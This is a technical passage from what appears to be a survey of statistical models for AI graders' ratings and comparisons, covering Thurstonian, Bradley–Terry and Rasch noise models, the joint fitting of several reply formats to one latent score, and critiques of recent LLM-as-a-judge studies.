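In a Thurstonian model of a comparison, both answers receive noise. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with twice the variance of one draw, so

P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((θₓ − θᵧ) / (σ√2)).

The answer at 0.4 beats one at 0.0 with probability Φ(0.4/1.41) = Φ(0.28), or 61 percent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this formula with σ fixed at 1 to place 500 concepts on a scale of a language model's preferences. It fits the scores to 12,500 comparisons and uses them to predict the model's choices for all 124,750 possible pairs.

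The formula assumes that the two draws are independent. If something makes the grader harsher toward both answers, that shared noise shifts separate ratings but cancels in a comparison, so correlation between the draws matters for format effects. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a variance of 1 instead of 2, and the win probability rises from 61 to 66 percent. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) allows for such correlations.

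The formula also assumes that the noise has the same standard deviation for every answer. Suppose our answer scores 0.4 and its noise still has a standard deviation of 1, while a rival scores 0.2 and its noise has a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold of 0.8, the grader accepts the rival 38 percent of the time and our answer only 34 percent, yet our answer wins 54 percent of direct comparisons. Which answer is better appears to depend on the format, although each answer has only one latent score.

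Equal noise can't be taken for granted. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) studied three small language models answering factual questions, using the average log-probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. Because the models were answering questions rather than grading, this result is only a reason to check the equal-noise assumption for graders.

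To allow ties, the model adds a band around zero. The grader declares a winner only if the noisy difference exceeds a threshold *t* in either direction:

P(*x* wins) = Φ((θₓ − θᵧ − *t*) / (σ√2)),
P(*y* wins) = Φ((θᵧ − θₓ − *t*) / (σ√2)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If *t* is 0.5, our answer wins 47 percent of the time, ties 27 percent and loses 26 percent. The Rao–Kupper model does the same with logistic noise. The Davidson model instead gives a tie its own weight, which is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* extends both to language-model comparisons.

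Mathematically, a comparison with ties is an ordinal rating of the difference between two latent scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one ordered-logistic formula for both ratings and comparisons, treating "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" as three ordered categories. Five verdicts, from a strong win to a strong loss, need four thresholds. The thresholds need not be symmetric around zero. If a grader favors the first answer, the second needs a larger lead to win, and shifting all the thresholds together can represent this position bias.

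### Logistic and normal versions

The Bradley–Terry model, which is common in rankings of language models, uses a logistic curve for comparisons:

P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₓ − θᵧ))).

Webb and Picinali describe the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model as the logistic and probit cases of one family. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the family to any model in which the probability that one item beats another is a fixed function of the difference in their scores.

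A logistic curve with a slope of about 1.7 stays within one percentage point of the normal curve everywhere, but the two models' scores are in different units. A win probability of 61 percent corresponds to a gap of 0.40 in our Thurstonian example and 0.45 in the Bradley–Terry model, so one can't combine scores from the two without converting them.

The normal and rescaled logistic curves differ most, in relative terms, for lopsided contests. When the favorite leads by three standard deviations of the difference, the underdog's chance of winning is about 1 in 740 under the normal model and about 1 in 170 under the rescaled logistic model. A single upset therefore moves the fitted scores more under the normal model.

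Normal noise has a practical advantage for studying formats because the same noise produces an ordinal probit for ratings and Thurstone's formula for comparisons. Logistic noise on each answer doesn't lead exactly to Bradley–Terry, which requires noise from the skewed Gumbel distribution. An analyst who uses a graded-response model for ratings and Bradley–Terry for comparisons has therefore assumed two slightly different kinds of noise, though the numerical effect is small.

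### Rasch models

Rasch models remove discrimination altogether. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted one to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The model describes the choice between each rating and the one below it:

log(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = θ − δ − *s* − τₖ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, *s* the severity of the rater and τₖ the threshold for category *k*. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same form for AI graders that score on scales such as 1–10. It warns that averaging such scores as if their steps were equal can reverse estimated effects, and that more data does not fix the error.

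Because every rater's replies respond equally sharply to θ, a rater that is stricter on one comment is stricter on all of them. This need not hold if discrimination can vary. For example, a yes/no prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.8 gives "Yes" 3 percent of the time for answers at θ = −1 and 92 percent of the time for answers at θ = 2. A prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 gives "Yes" 32 and 68 percent of the time for the same answers, so neither prompt is stricter on all answers.

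In the Rasch tradition, analysts treat a poor fit as evidence about the questions or raters and should not add parameters to remove it. This helps when the aim is to find a faulty format. But formats may well differ in discrimination, so an analyst using a Rasch model can reject a shared score merely because one format is noisier. Choi and colleagues avoided the closely related partial credit model because it gives every prompt the same discrimination.

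Rasch thresholds also differ in meaning, since each one marks the score at which two neighboring ratings are equally likely. They can come out in the wrong order. If the threshold between 3 and 4 lies below the one between 2 and 3, 3 is never the most likely rating. Sachdeva and Boudol found no overall order in the thresholds for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed fairly well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so good agreement does not guarantee that a grader uses the steps of a scale as intended. A graded-response model forces its thresholds into order, so a rarely used rating appears as two thresholds close together.

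### What noise means for an AI grader

Thurstone modeled an observer whose impressions fluctuate. An AI grader's replies vary for several reasons, and the noise in a fitted model depends on which of these sources of variation are present in the data.

Random sampling is the simplest source of variation in a grader's scores. Above temperature zero, a grader samples each score from a probability distribution, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight samples to estimate the mean. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores correlated with the intended levels at about 0.88 at all three temperatures, but those levels were far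 apart and easy to rank.

When the reply is a single token, sampling at temperature *T* divides the log-odds of "Yes" by *T*, which in a logistic yes/no model is the same as dividing the discrimination by *T*. Our 34 percent chance of "Yes" at temperature 1 becomes 22 percent at 0.5 and approaches zero as the temperature falls further. The log-odds between neighboring ratings in a Rasch-type model change in the same way. The discrimination estimated from sampled replies therefore depends partly on the temperature the analyst chose, and comparing it between formats makes sense only at the same temperature.

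This interpretation fails if the grader writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then changes the reasoning too. Cacioli found a similar effect in question answering. Raising the temperature moved the models' decision threshold, but it also changed how well the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because the models were generating different answers.

The token probabilities already reflect the sampling noise, so there is no need to sample answers. A "Yes" probability of 0.34 means the score is 0.4 noise units below the threshold. Maia Polo and colleagues fit scores and thresholds to the probabilities of all the ratings by minimizing the total absolute difference between the modeled and observed probabilities. They set the first threshold to zero to fix the origin. When a grader reasons before answering, they run it many times and count how often it gives each rating,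 because the probabilities at the end of one chain of reasoning reflect only that chain.

Prompt wording also causes variation. A paraphrase that makes the grader stricter toward every answer shifts the thresholds. If a paraphrase instead raises some answers and lowers others, a model with one score per answer can only treat the changes as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) pools choices from several prompt versions, both answer orders and repeated samples into one table of wins. Pooling is convenient but can make bias look like noise. If a grader always chose the first answer, each answer would get half the wins, and the fitted model would show two equal answers and highly random choices.

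Repeated calls at temperature zero may supply almost no noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four graders ten times on identical inputs at this setting. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The remaining variation is concentrated in a few items. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts differed between two runs 4.9 percent of the time overall. It changed its verdict at least once on about one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons two runs differed about 40 percent of the time. A threshold model predicts this pattern, because a little noise can change the verdict only when the latent score is near a threshold.

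If a grader always gives the same reply to the same call, that reply shows which side of the threshold the answer is on but not how far away it is, and repeating the call adds no information. If the analyst enters ten identical "No" replies as independent observations with unit noise, the model will place the answer far below the threshold, even though it could be just under it. The estimated discrimination may also grow without limit, because the steeper the curve, the better it fits noiseless replies. Ahn penalizes large discriminations to prevent this.

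### Choosing a model

| Replies | Suitable model | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One threshold, with normal or logistic noise | Vary prompts or use token probabilities, since one fixed reply shows only a side |
| Rating with a few levels | Ordinal probit, or graded-response if discrimination varies | Merge levels the grader hardly uses |
| 0–100 score | Group into about ten bands, then treat as a rating | Place the bands around the multiples of five that graders favor |
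| Choice between two answers | Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry | Present each pair in both orders |
| Choice with ties or strengths | Thresholds on the difference in scores | Allow asymmetric thresholds if the order is fixed |

The choice of model also depends on the amount of data. On a five-point scale, a graded-response model has five parameters per grader (one discrimination and four thresholds). The Dawid–Skene model, an older method that ignores the order of the ratings, estimates a five-by-five table of probabilities for each grader, with 20 free values. Ahn shows that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. With only a few dozen items, it may be best to give all the prompts or graders the same discrimination, or to use a prior that keeps the values close together, while thousands of items can be enough to estimate separate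 values.

For a single format, the choice between normal and logistic noise rarely changes the ranking, but an analyst who plans to combine ratings and comparisons on one scale has a reason to prefer normal noise.

### A graded-response model of seven graders

Choi and colleagues give the most detailed application of these models to AI graders. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama 4 models, all at temperature zero. The graders scored news summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (TopicalChat), answers to user queries (HelpSteer-2) and generated images (VIEScore). These datasets have 20 criteria in all, such as fluency and helpfulness, each scored on a scale with 2 to 11 points.

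Each grader graded every item under the original prompt and three altered versions: one with typing errors in five words, one with up to three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Choi and colleagues fitted a separate model for each grader and criterion, giving each item one latent score with a standard normal prior. Because the graders ran at temperature zero, the noise in the fitted models comes mostly from disagreement between prompt versions.

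Their measure of prompt consistency starts with the items that received the same rating under one version of the prompt. It takes the variance of those items' latent scores and averages it over the ratings, which shows how tightly each rating groups items of similar quality. If *V* is this average, the measure is

C_V = (standard deviation of *V* across versions) / (mean of *V* across versions).

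Lower is better, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10, following conventions in analytical chemistry and clinical research. Their second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the latent scores that does not come from uncertainty in estimating them:

ρ = Var(estimated scores) / (Var(estimated scores) + average estimation variance).

They require at least 0.70. The table summarizes the results, with each combination of a grader and a criterion counted once.

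| Dataset | C_V | ρ | Combinations that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.04–0.92 | 0.55–0.94 | 9 of 28 |
| TopicalChat (dialogue) | 0.03–0.52 | 0.34–0.87 | 2 of 35 |
| HelpSteer-2 (answers) | 0.03–1.08 | 0.40–0.89 | 4 of 35 |
| VIEScore (images) | 0.16–1.32 | 0.80–0.96 | 0 of 42 |

GPT-4o passed both tests on 6 of the 20 criteria and Gemini on 3. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen3 each passed on 2, the two Llama models on 1 each, and the smaller Qwen3 on none. Gemini's results depended heavily on the task, with a C_V of 0.03 for helpfulness but at least 1.0 on every image criterion.

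Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent on text. The results for the two Qwen3 models support this only for summaries, where the larger model had a lower C_V on all four criteria. The larger model had a higher C_V on seven of the ten dialogue and answer criteria.

A more detailed rubric lowered the average C_V of all seven graders on TopicalChat. Also asking for written reasoning had mixed effects, with GPT-4o-mini's average rising to 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the original prompt. The original prompts may have caused some of the inconsistency. As printed, the SummEval prompt gives the rating range first as 1 to 3 and then as 1 to 5, and the TopicalChat prompt contains a similar conflict.

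C_V compares how tightly the versions group the items, and it does not directly measure whether they give the same ratings. If one version lowered every rating by one point, the groups would be unchanged and C_V would be zero. Two versions that each misplaced a different tenth of the items could also have almost equal values of *V*. C_V can also be high when ratings agree well. On two image criteria where Gemini's C_V exceeded 1, its McDonald's omega, an older measure of how closely the versions' ratings move together, was 0.95.

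Marginal reliability depends heavily on the number of rating levels. Suppose all four versions give identical yes/no replies and split the items in half. The replies then reveal only which half of a normal distribution each score lies in, which limits ρ to 2/π, or about 0.64, so even a perfectly consistent grader would fail the test. With a 90–10 split, the limit is about 0.34. With three equal groups it is 0.79, and with five it is 0.90. Small differences between the versions' thresholds can lift ρ a little above these limits by dividing the items more finely.

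This arithmetic may explain much of the pattern in the results. Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, when graders judged on a two-point scale whether a dialogue reply was understandable. Choi and colleagues also report in conference slides that a five-point scale raised Gemini's average reliability on TopicalChat from 0.71 to 0.92, but the first average includes two yes/no criteria that the second omits. On the three criteria common to both, it rose from 0.81 to 0.92, about what the extra levels would produce even if the grader's judgment were no better.

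Choi and colleagues did not test whether a latent score stays the same when the format changes. The prompt changes they tested, which were typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, leave the requested reply unchanged. They treat a structurally different prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own consistency check. They also tried three-, five- and seven-point scales, but they fitted each one separately and compared only C_V and ρ, not the latent scores of individual answers.

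### Are scores from separate fits comparable?

Choi and colleagues argue that latent scores, unlike thresholds, are comparable between graders. They observe that the model has far fewer unknowns than ratings once there are at least two prompt versions, and that the standard normal prior fixes the origin and unit of the scores. These observations show that the scores can be estimated for one grader, but they don't put two graders on the same scale, because the prior sets the mean and spread separately for each fit.

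If one grader's latent quality differences, noise and thresholds are all twice as large as another's, the two graders produce identical ratings and get identical fitted scores. The same happens if one grader's latent scores and thresholds are all one unit higher than the other's. A fitted score of 1 means roughly "one standard deviation above the average item in this batch, according to this grader". Fitted scores can therefore be used to compare how two graders rank a batch, but not to tell whether one grader's latent scores are more spread out or higher overall.

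The problem affects the study's comparison with people, which also relies on separate fits. One measure starts with the gap in median latent score between the items with the highest rating and those with the lowest, then divides the grader's gap by the human one. The ratios ranged from 0.86 to 4.40 and were nearly always above 1. Choi and colleagues interpret a high ratio to mean that the grader perceives a wider range of quality than people do.

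A high ratio can also arise because the grader seldom uses the ends of the scale. If people give the top and bottom ratings to 20 percent of items each, the medians of those groups are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If a grader gives them to only 2 percent each, the medians are about 4.7 apart. The ratio is 1.8 even if the grader and the people have exactly the same latent scores. (The slides define the measure differently, as a ratio of interquartile ranges, but report the same values.)

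The study also compares graders with humans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of latent scores must move to match another. It doesn't match scores item by item, so a grader that exactly reversed the human ranking could have a distance of zero if the distribution were symmetric. Choi and colleagues take a large distance combined with a ratio near 1 as evidence of leniency or strictness, but the prior gives both sets of scores a mean near zero, which removes most of any overall difference in leniency.

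The same limitation applies when one grader answers in two formats. If an analyst fits the yes/no replies and the 1–5 ratings separately, both sets of scores will have about the same mean and spread whether or not they reflect the same judgment. To put them on one scale, the analyst must fit both formats together, with one score for each item they share.

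## Fitting several formats to one latent score

An analyst can put several formats on one scale by giving each item a single latent score and each format its own thresholds and discrimination, and estimating them all together. Choi and colleagues use this structure for versions of one prompt, but it can also cover a yes/no question, a 1–5 rating and a comparison. However, a comparison involves two items, and the replies in any one format determine only part of the common scale.

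### The joint likelihood

Let θᵢ be the latent score of item *i*. A format *m* that judges one item at a time has a discrimination *a*ₘ, which is one over its noise, and thresholds τₘₖ:

P(reply ≥ *k*) = Φ(*a*ₘ(θᵢ − τₘₖ)).

Comparisons have their own discrimination *c* and thresholds *t*ₖ on the gap between two scores:

P(verdict ≥ *k*) = Φ(*c*(θᵢ − θⱼ − *t*ₖ)).

The joint likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the observed replies:

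*L* = ∏ P(reply to item *i* in format *m*) × ∏ P(verdict on items *i* and *j*).

The formats are linked only through the shared scores. In the earlier example, the thresholds were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for ratings and 0.8 for yes/no. If every discrimination is 1 and scores follow a standard normal distribution across items, the best estimate of an item's score before any replies is 0. A rating of 4 raises it to 0.48. If the grader also answers "Yes", the estimate rises to 0.89. If it answers "No" instead, the estimate falls to 0.21. After a 4 and a "No", the standard deviation of the score is still 0.65, down from 1 before any replies, so one reply in each format does not locate an item precisely.

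Multiplying the probabilities assumes that replies are independent once the scores are known. If a grader marks an answer down in both formats for the same reason, the model counts one piece of evidence twice.

### What the replies can identify

A parameter is identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parameters can be identified from comparisons alone. In its model, the probability that judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* depends on γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where *s* is a score and γₖ is the judge's discrimination. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every score and halving every discrimination. Xu and colleagues prove that shifting and rescaling are the only ambiguities, provided at least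 two scores differ. If all the scores were equal, every comparison would be a coin flip and the discriminations could take any value. To remove the ambiguities, they require the scores to sum to zero, the logarithms of the discriminations to sum to zero, and the discriminations to be positive so that the scale can't be reversed.

Their proof assumes that every judge can compare every pair. AI graders usually compare answers to the same prompt, so standard preference datasets for language models consist of disconnected groups, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. The scores for each prompt then have their own arbitrary constant, so comparisons within prompts can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another, or whether both are bad. Ratings of the same answers connect the groups.

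Ratings locate items relative to thresholds, so they can compare items across prompts. But a single rating per item gives only the share of items in each category, and any discrimination can reproduce those shares if the thresholds are adjusted to match. A second format adds the correlation between the two sets of replies. In the normal model, the noisy values behind the replies have a correlation of *r*₁*r*₂, where each *r* is a format's reliability, the correlation between its noisy values and the latent score. A correlation of 0.48 could therefore mean a reliability of 0.8 for the ratings and 0.6 for the yes/no verdicts, or the reverse.

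Adding a third format gives three correlations, which determine the three reliabilities. Ahn applies the same rule to graders, using a closely related model that needs at least three of them. An analyst with only two formats and one reply in each has to add something, such as repeated replies with fresh noise or the assumption that both formats have equal discrimination.

As with one format, the analyst has to fix the origin and unit of the scores, but only once for all the formats together. Each format's thresholds and discrimination are then properties of the grader that the analyst can estimate from the data. Setting a format's discrimination to 1 as well would assume an answer to one of the questions under study.

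Unused categories cause a different problem. If a grader never gives a 1 or a 2, the likelihood keeps improving as the threshold for a 3 moves toward minus infinity. If it skips a middle category, the two thresholds around that category merge. A prior keeps the estimates finite, but they then reflect the prior rather than the grader. Merging the unused categories before fitting avoids this and loses almost no information about the items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries, includes a check that both groups use all five categories. In a joint fit, the check has to cover every format, because if a grader answers yes to every item under a yes/no prompt, the threshold for that prompt can't be estimated.

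### Linking a yes/no question by hand

Suppose the ratings have already placed two items at −0.2 and 1.8. Asked for yes or no, the grader says "Yes" to the first 15.9 percent of the time and to the second 84.1 percent of the time. The normal curve converts these percentages into −1 and 1, which gives two equations for the yes/no discrimination *a* and threshold τ:

*a*(−0.2 − τ) = −1
*a*(1.8 − τ) = 1

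Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2*a* = 2, so *a* = 1. Substituting this into either equation gives τ = 0.8. These values put the yes/no question on the same scale as the ratings.

The link needs at least two common items with different scores. If an item at 0.4 gets a "Yes" 34.5 percent of the time, we learn only that *a*(0.4 − τ) = −0.4. A discrimination of 1 with a threshold of 0.8 satisfies this equation, but so does 2 with 0.6, or 0.5 with 1.2. A second item at 0.4 would give the same equation.

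The items' scores should be far apart. With 100 independent replies to each of the items at −0.2 and 1.8, the estimated discrimination has a standard error of about 0.11. If the items were at 0.7 and 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.89, leaving the discrimination almost unknown. Further items make the estimate more precise and test the link. Under the solution above, an item at 0.4 should get a "Yes" 34 percent of the time. If the true figure were 60 percent, no single threshold and discrimination would fit all three items.

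Comparisons can be linked to the latent score in the same way. If each item in a comparison receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the item at 1.8 should beat the one at −0.2 in 92 percent of comparisons, which is Φ(2/√2). If it wins only 84.1 percent, averaged over both orders, then 2*c* = 1, so the discrimination *c* is 0.5 rather than the 0.71 implied by the ratings. A model that forces ratings and comparisons to share a unit can't represent this extra noise.

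### Estimating the model

With hundreds of items, software estimates the scores, thresholds and discriminations together. Choi and colleagues use Bayesian sampling with standard normal priors for the scores and the thresholds, and they constrain the thresholds to be in order. Their prior for the discriminations has a median of 1, and 95 percent of it lies between about 0.38 and 2.7. A standard normal prior may be too narrow for the threshold of a lenient yes/no format. If the discrimination is 1 and the grader accepts 98 percent of items, the threshold is near −2.9, and this prior would pull the estimate toward zero.

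Ahn keeps the thresholds in order by estimating the lowest one and then a positive step from each threshold to the next. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating scores and estimating parameters. It uses the current thresholds and discriminations to calculate the probability that an item's score is each of 150 values between −4.5 and 4.5. It then divides each rating among those values in proportion to their probabilities, and re-estimates each grader's parameters from the fractional counts. Using a single best score for each item would be risky when items have few replies, because the scores would fit some of the noise and inflate the discrimination estimates.

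An analyst can treat each format as a grader and use Ahn's algorithm unchanged for ratings and yes/no verdicts. With comparisons, the algorithm can no longer process one item at a time, because comparisons tie the scores of different items together. Bayesian sampling works for both single-item replies and comparisons.

When the grader's token probabilities are available, they can replace sampled replies as soft counts. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.34, the analyst enters 0.34 of a "Yes" and 0.66 of a "No". This requires the probabilities of all permitted replies, which commercial services may not supply. When Licht and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ratings from 1 to 9, the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90 percent of texts these lacked at least one of the nine digits.

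*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* models the log-odds of a grader's choice directly, as the sum of the item's shared preference times the grader's discrimination, the grader's own leaning toward one answer, and a shift for each change to the prompt. Each shift has a part common to all graders and a part specific to each grader. An analyst could treat a format as such a change, but would also have to let the discrimination vary by format, because a shift can't represent a format that shrinks every difference in preference.

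Treating soft counts, or several replies to one item, as independent observations makes the reported intervals too narrow. A bootstrap can avoid this by resampling whole prompts, each with all its answers and all the replies to those answers, and refitting the model each time. The results should include intervals for differences between scores, since a difference can be estimated precisely even when both scores are uncertain.

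Treating discriminations as equal when they differ also makes the intervals for the scores unreliable. Xu and colleagues simulated comparisons by judges with different discriminations and built 95 percent intervals for the scores. When the model estimated each judge's discrimination, the intervals contained the true score close to 95 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that treated the judges as equal had lower coverage, which fell further as the number of comparisons grew because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. The same could happen when a model treats formats with different discriminations as equal.

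### Ratings and comparisons together on MT-Bench

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, by Katoch, Selby and colleagues, comes closest to a joint fit of ratings and comparisons by AI graders. It uses data from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations in which GPT-4 both scores single answers and compares pairs. Each model that wrote answers has one latent score, rather than a separate score for each answer. A Rasch model describes the ratings and an extended Bradley–Terry model describes the comparisons, with extra terms for position, answer length and a judge's preference for models from its own provider.

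Katoch and colleagues estimate a position effect of −0.165 on the log-odds scale, so the first of two equally good answers wins about 46 percent of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its equally good rival wins about 54 percent of the time, and one from the judge's own provider about 60 percent. These biases can distort rankings when the schedule is unbalanced, as in the MT-Bench data, where Claude v1 appeared second much more often than first and Llama 13B appeared mostly first. Kendall's tau between the corrected ranking and a plain Bradley–Terry ranking was 0.80, which means the two rankings ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently.

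The paper prints the 95 percent interval for the position effect as −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although the text presents the effect as established. A minus sign is probably missing, because an interval from −0.253 to −0.076 would be centered on the estimate, just as the interval for the length effect is centered on its own estimate. The paper gives no interval for the preference for the judge's own provider.

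That preference is also hard to identify. If GPT-4 were the only judge, raising its preference for OpenAI's models and lowering their ability by the same amount would leave every predicted comparison unchanged. The paper reports a spread across judges, so the data may include others, but it doesn't list them. Removing a favorable bias should lower the favored models' scores, yet the paper reports that models affiliated with the provider received the largest upward corrections. The other corrections or the addition of the ratings might explain this, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

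A more basic weakness for comparing formats is that the method uses one unit of ability for both. It assumes that a one-point difference in ability changes the log-odds of winning a comparison by a fixed amount, and the log-odds between neighboring ratings by the same amount. Suppose ratings respond twice as sharply as the method assumes and comparisons half as sharply. A model with a true ability of 1.0 that appears only in comparisons would get an estimate of 0.5, and a model with a true ability of 0.6 that appears only in ratings would get 1.2, so the weaker model would rank higher. Katoch and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method can rank models that appear in only one of the two data sources, but this depends on the shared unit.

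Even graders that use the same format are unlikely to be equally responsive. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how strongly the scores of six AI graders from different providers responded to whether an answer was correct. The coefficients ranged from 0.32 to 0.87.

Research on image quality offers a more flexible model. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, combined human ratings and comparisons of more than 4,000 images from four datasets. To link the datasets, they collected extra comparisons between images from different datasets. For each dataset, they estimated a slope and an offset that convert its ratings to the common scale, and a factor for its noise. This linear conversion fit well. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) uses the same kind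 of conversion for compressed video. Both methods treat ratings as continuous, so a 1–5 or yes/no format would still need thresholds.

Katoch and colleagues also had to choose how much each kind of data should count. They raise the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and that of the ratings to the power 1 − ω, and set ω to 0.5. This gives equal weight to each observation, rather than to each format. Halving both log-likelihoods doesn't move their combined maximum, so apart from the effect of a penalty that shrinks the estimates, the result is the same as with no weights. If there are ten times as many comparisons as ratings, the comparisons will usually dominate. Katoch and colleagues warn that ω needs to be chosen carefully. Estimating a discrimination for each format would reduce the need for such a choice, because a noisier format would then get less weight in the likelihood.

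The paper's simulation covers 30 models, six ways of scheduling comparisons, and data in which 10, 50 or 90 percent of the observations are ratings. In almost all settings, the joint model recovered the true ranking from fewer observations than win rates or average scores did, and its advantage was largest when some models were compared much more often than others. These results support correcting for bias, but the simulation did not compare the joint model with one that gives each format its own discrimination. The MT-Bench analysis also did not test whether the corrected ranking agrees better with human judgment.

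### What separate thresholds and discriminations add

Ahn's AGORA provides better evidence on accuracy, although it combines graders instead of formats. Ahn had ten language models rate summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22), and drew 100 random panels of five from these models. AGORA estimated the latent scores without human labels. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, for samples of 50 items and for the full datasets of 1,600, 360 and 19,725 items.

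| Method | SummEval, 50 / all | Topical-Chat, 50 / all | WMT22, 50 / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Separate thresholds, equal discrimination | 0.527 / 0.551 | 0.713 / 0.703 | 0.445 / 0.435 |
| Separate thresholds and discriminations | 0.540 / 0.564 | 0.723 / 0.718 | 0.450 / 0.439 |
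| Full AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |
| Pairwise AGORA | 0.538 / 0.558 | 0.721 / 0.705 | 0.449 / 0.363 |

The full method also uses correlations between criteria such as coherence and relevance. It beat the average rating in at least 95 percent of the panels on every dataset, but the gains were small, at most 0.027. Separate thresholds alone added almost nothing on two of the three datasets, and separate discriminations added more. We would expect thresholds to add little when every grader rates every item on the same scale, because a strict grader then lowers all the scores and hardly changes the order of the items. Thresholds matter more if different items are judged in different formats, or if a quality cutoff has to stay the same when the format changes, but the study tested neither case.

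One grader, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.566 by itself on the full SummEval data, nearly the same as the average AGORA panel. But identifying it as the best grader in advance would have required human labels.

The pairwise version gives each grader its own discrimination and, optionally, its own tie band. Ahn derived the comparisons from the graders' ratings, counting the higher-rated item as the winner and equal ratings as a tie, instead of asking the graders to compare items. The experiment therefore shows how well the method handles comparisons, but not whether a grader's real comparisons reflect the same scores as its ratings.

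Ahn's conclusion that AGORA extends to comparisons without loss of accuracy holds relative to other pairwise methods, which AGORA matched or beat. But on the full translation data, its correlation fell from 0.439 with ratings to 0.363 with comparisons, probably because there were too few comparisons. Ahn limited each dataset to 25,000 pairs, so each of the 19,725 translations appeared in only two or three.

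### How many items a joint fit needs

The number of common items needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. Ranking items takes relatively few, because moderate errors in the thresholds and discriminations barely change the order. Ahn gives the example of five graders whose reliabilities range from 0.4 to 0.8. With perfect knowledge of the graders, the squared correlation between estimated and true scores would be 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the plain average. In 4,000 simulated datasets, the fitted model beat the average 47 percent of the time with 25 items and 96 percent of the time with 100. The number of items needed to beat the average grows with the inverse square of the relative spread in reliability, so halving the spread roughly quadruples the number. Weighting the graders or formats doesn't help if they are all equally reliable.

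Measuring the thresholds themselves takes more data. Suppose a yes/no format has a discrimination of 1 and a threshold of 0.8, and that we know every item's latent score, with the scores following a standard normal distribution. With one independent reply per item, 50 common items give standard errors of about 0.26 for the threshold and 0.29 for the discrimination. Reducing both to 0.1 takes about 430 items. A real analysis needs more items because it also has to estimate the scores, and still more if the threshold is far from most of those scores.

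In Ahn's calculations, the Dawid–Skene model needed about 3.6 times as many items as AGORA to reach the same accuracy on a three-point scale, and 12 times as many on a five-point scale.

These calculations assume independent noise. Graders from the same family might share errors, but Ahn found that AGORA beat the average rating in 96 percent of panels with two related models. One grader's answers in two formats are likely to share more errors than the answers of two related graders, so this result is only partly reassuring.

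### What ordinal replies cannot reveal

Sunkavalli shows that ordered categories can make some questions unanswerable, however much data there is. Sunkavalli considers a panel of AI graders and several reference measures, called anchors, such as human scores. If the anchors and the graders share an error, for instance because both favor long answers, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Sunkavalli wants to estimate the correlation between an anchor's error and the error the graders share.

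With continuous scores, two graders and two anchors are enough to estimate this correlation if the graders' errors have a single common source that affects them all equally. If all the scores are ordinal, the correlation can't be estimated however many anchors there are. Each variable's thresholds can absorb any change in its origin and unit, so the data determine only the correlations between the underlying variables. They don't determine the size of an anchor's error relative to the graders' common error, and each new ordinal anchor adds another unknown unit. Sunkavalli constructs two sets of parameters that imply exactly the same data, although the error correlation is 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other.

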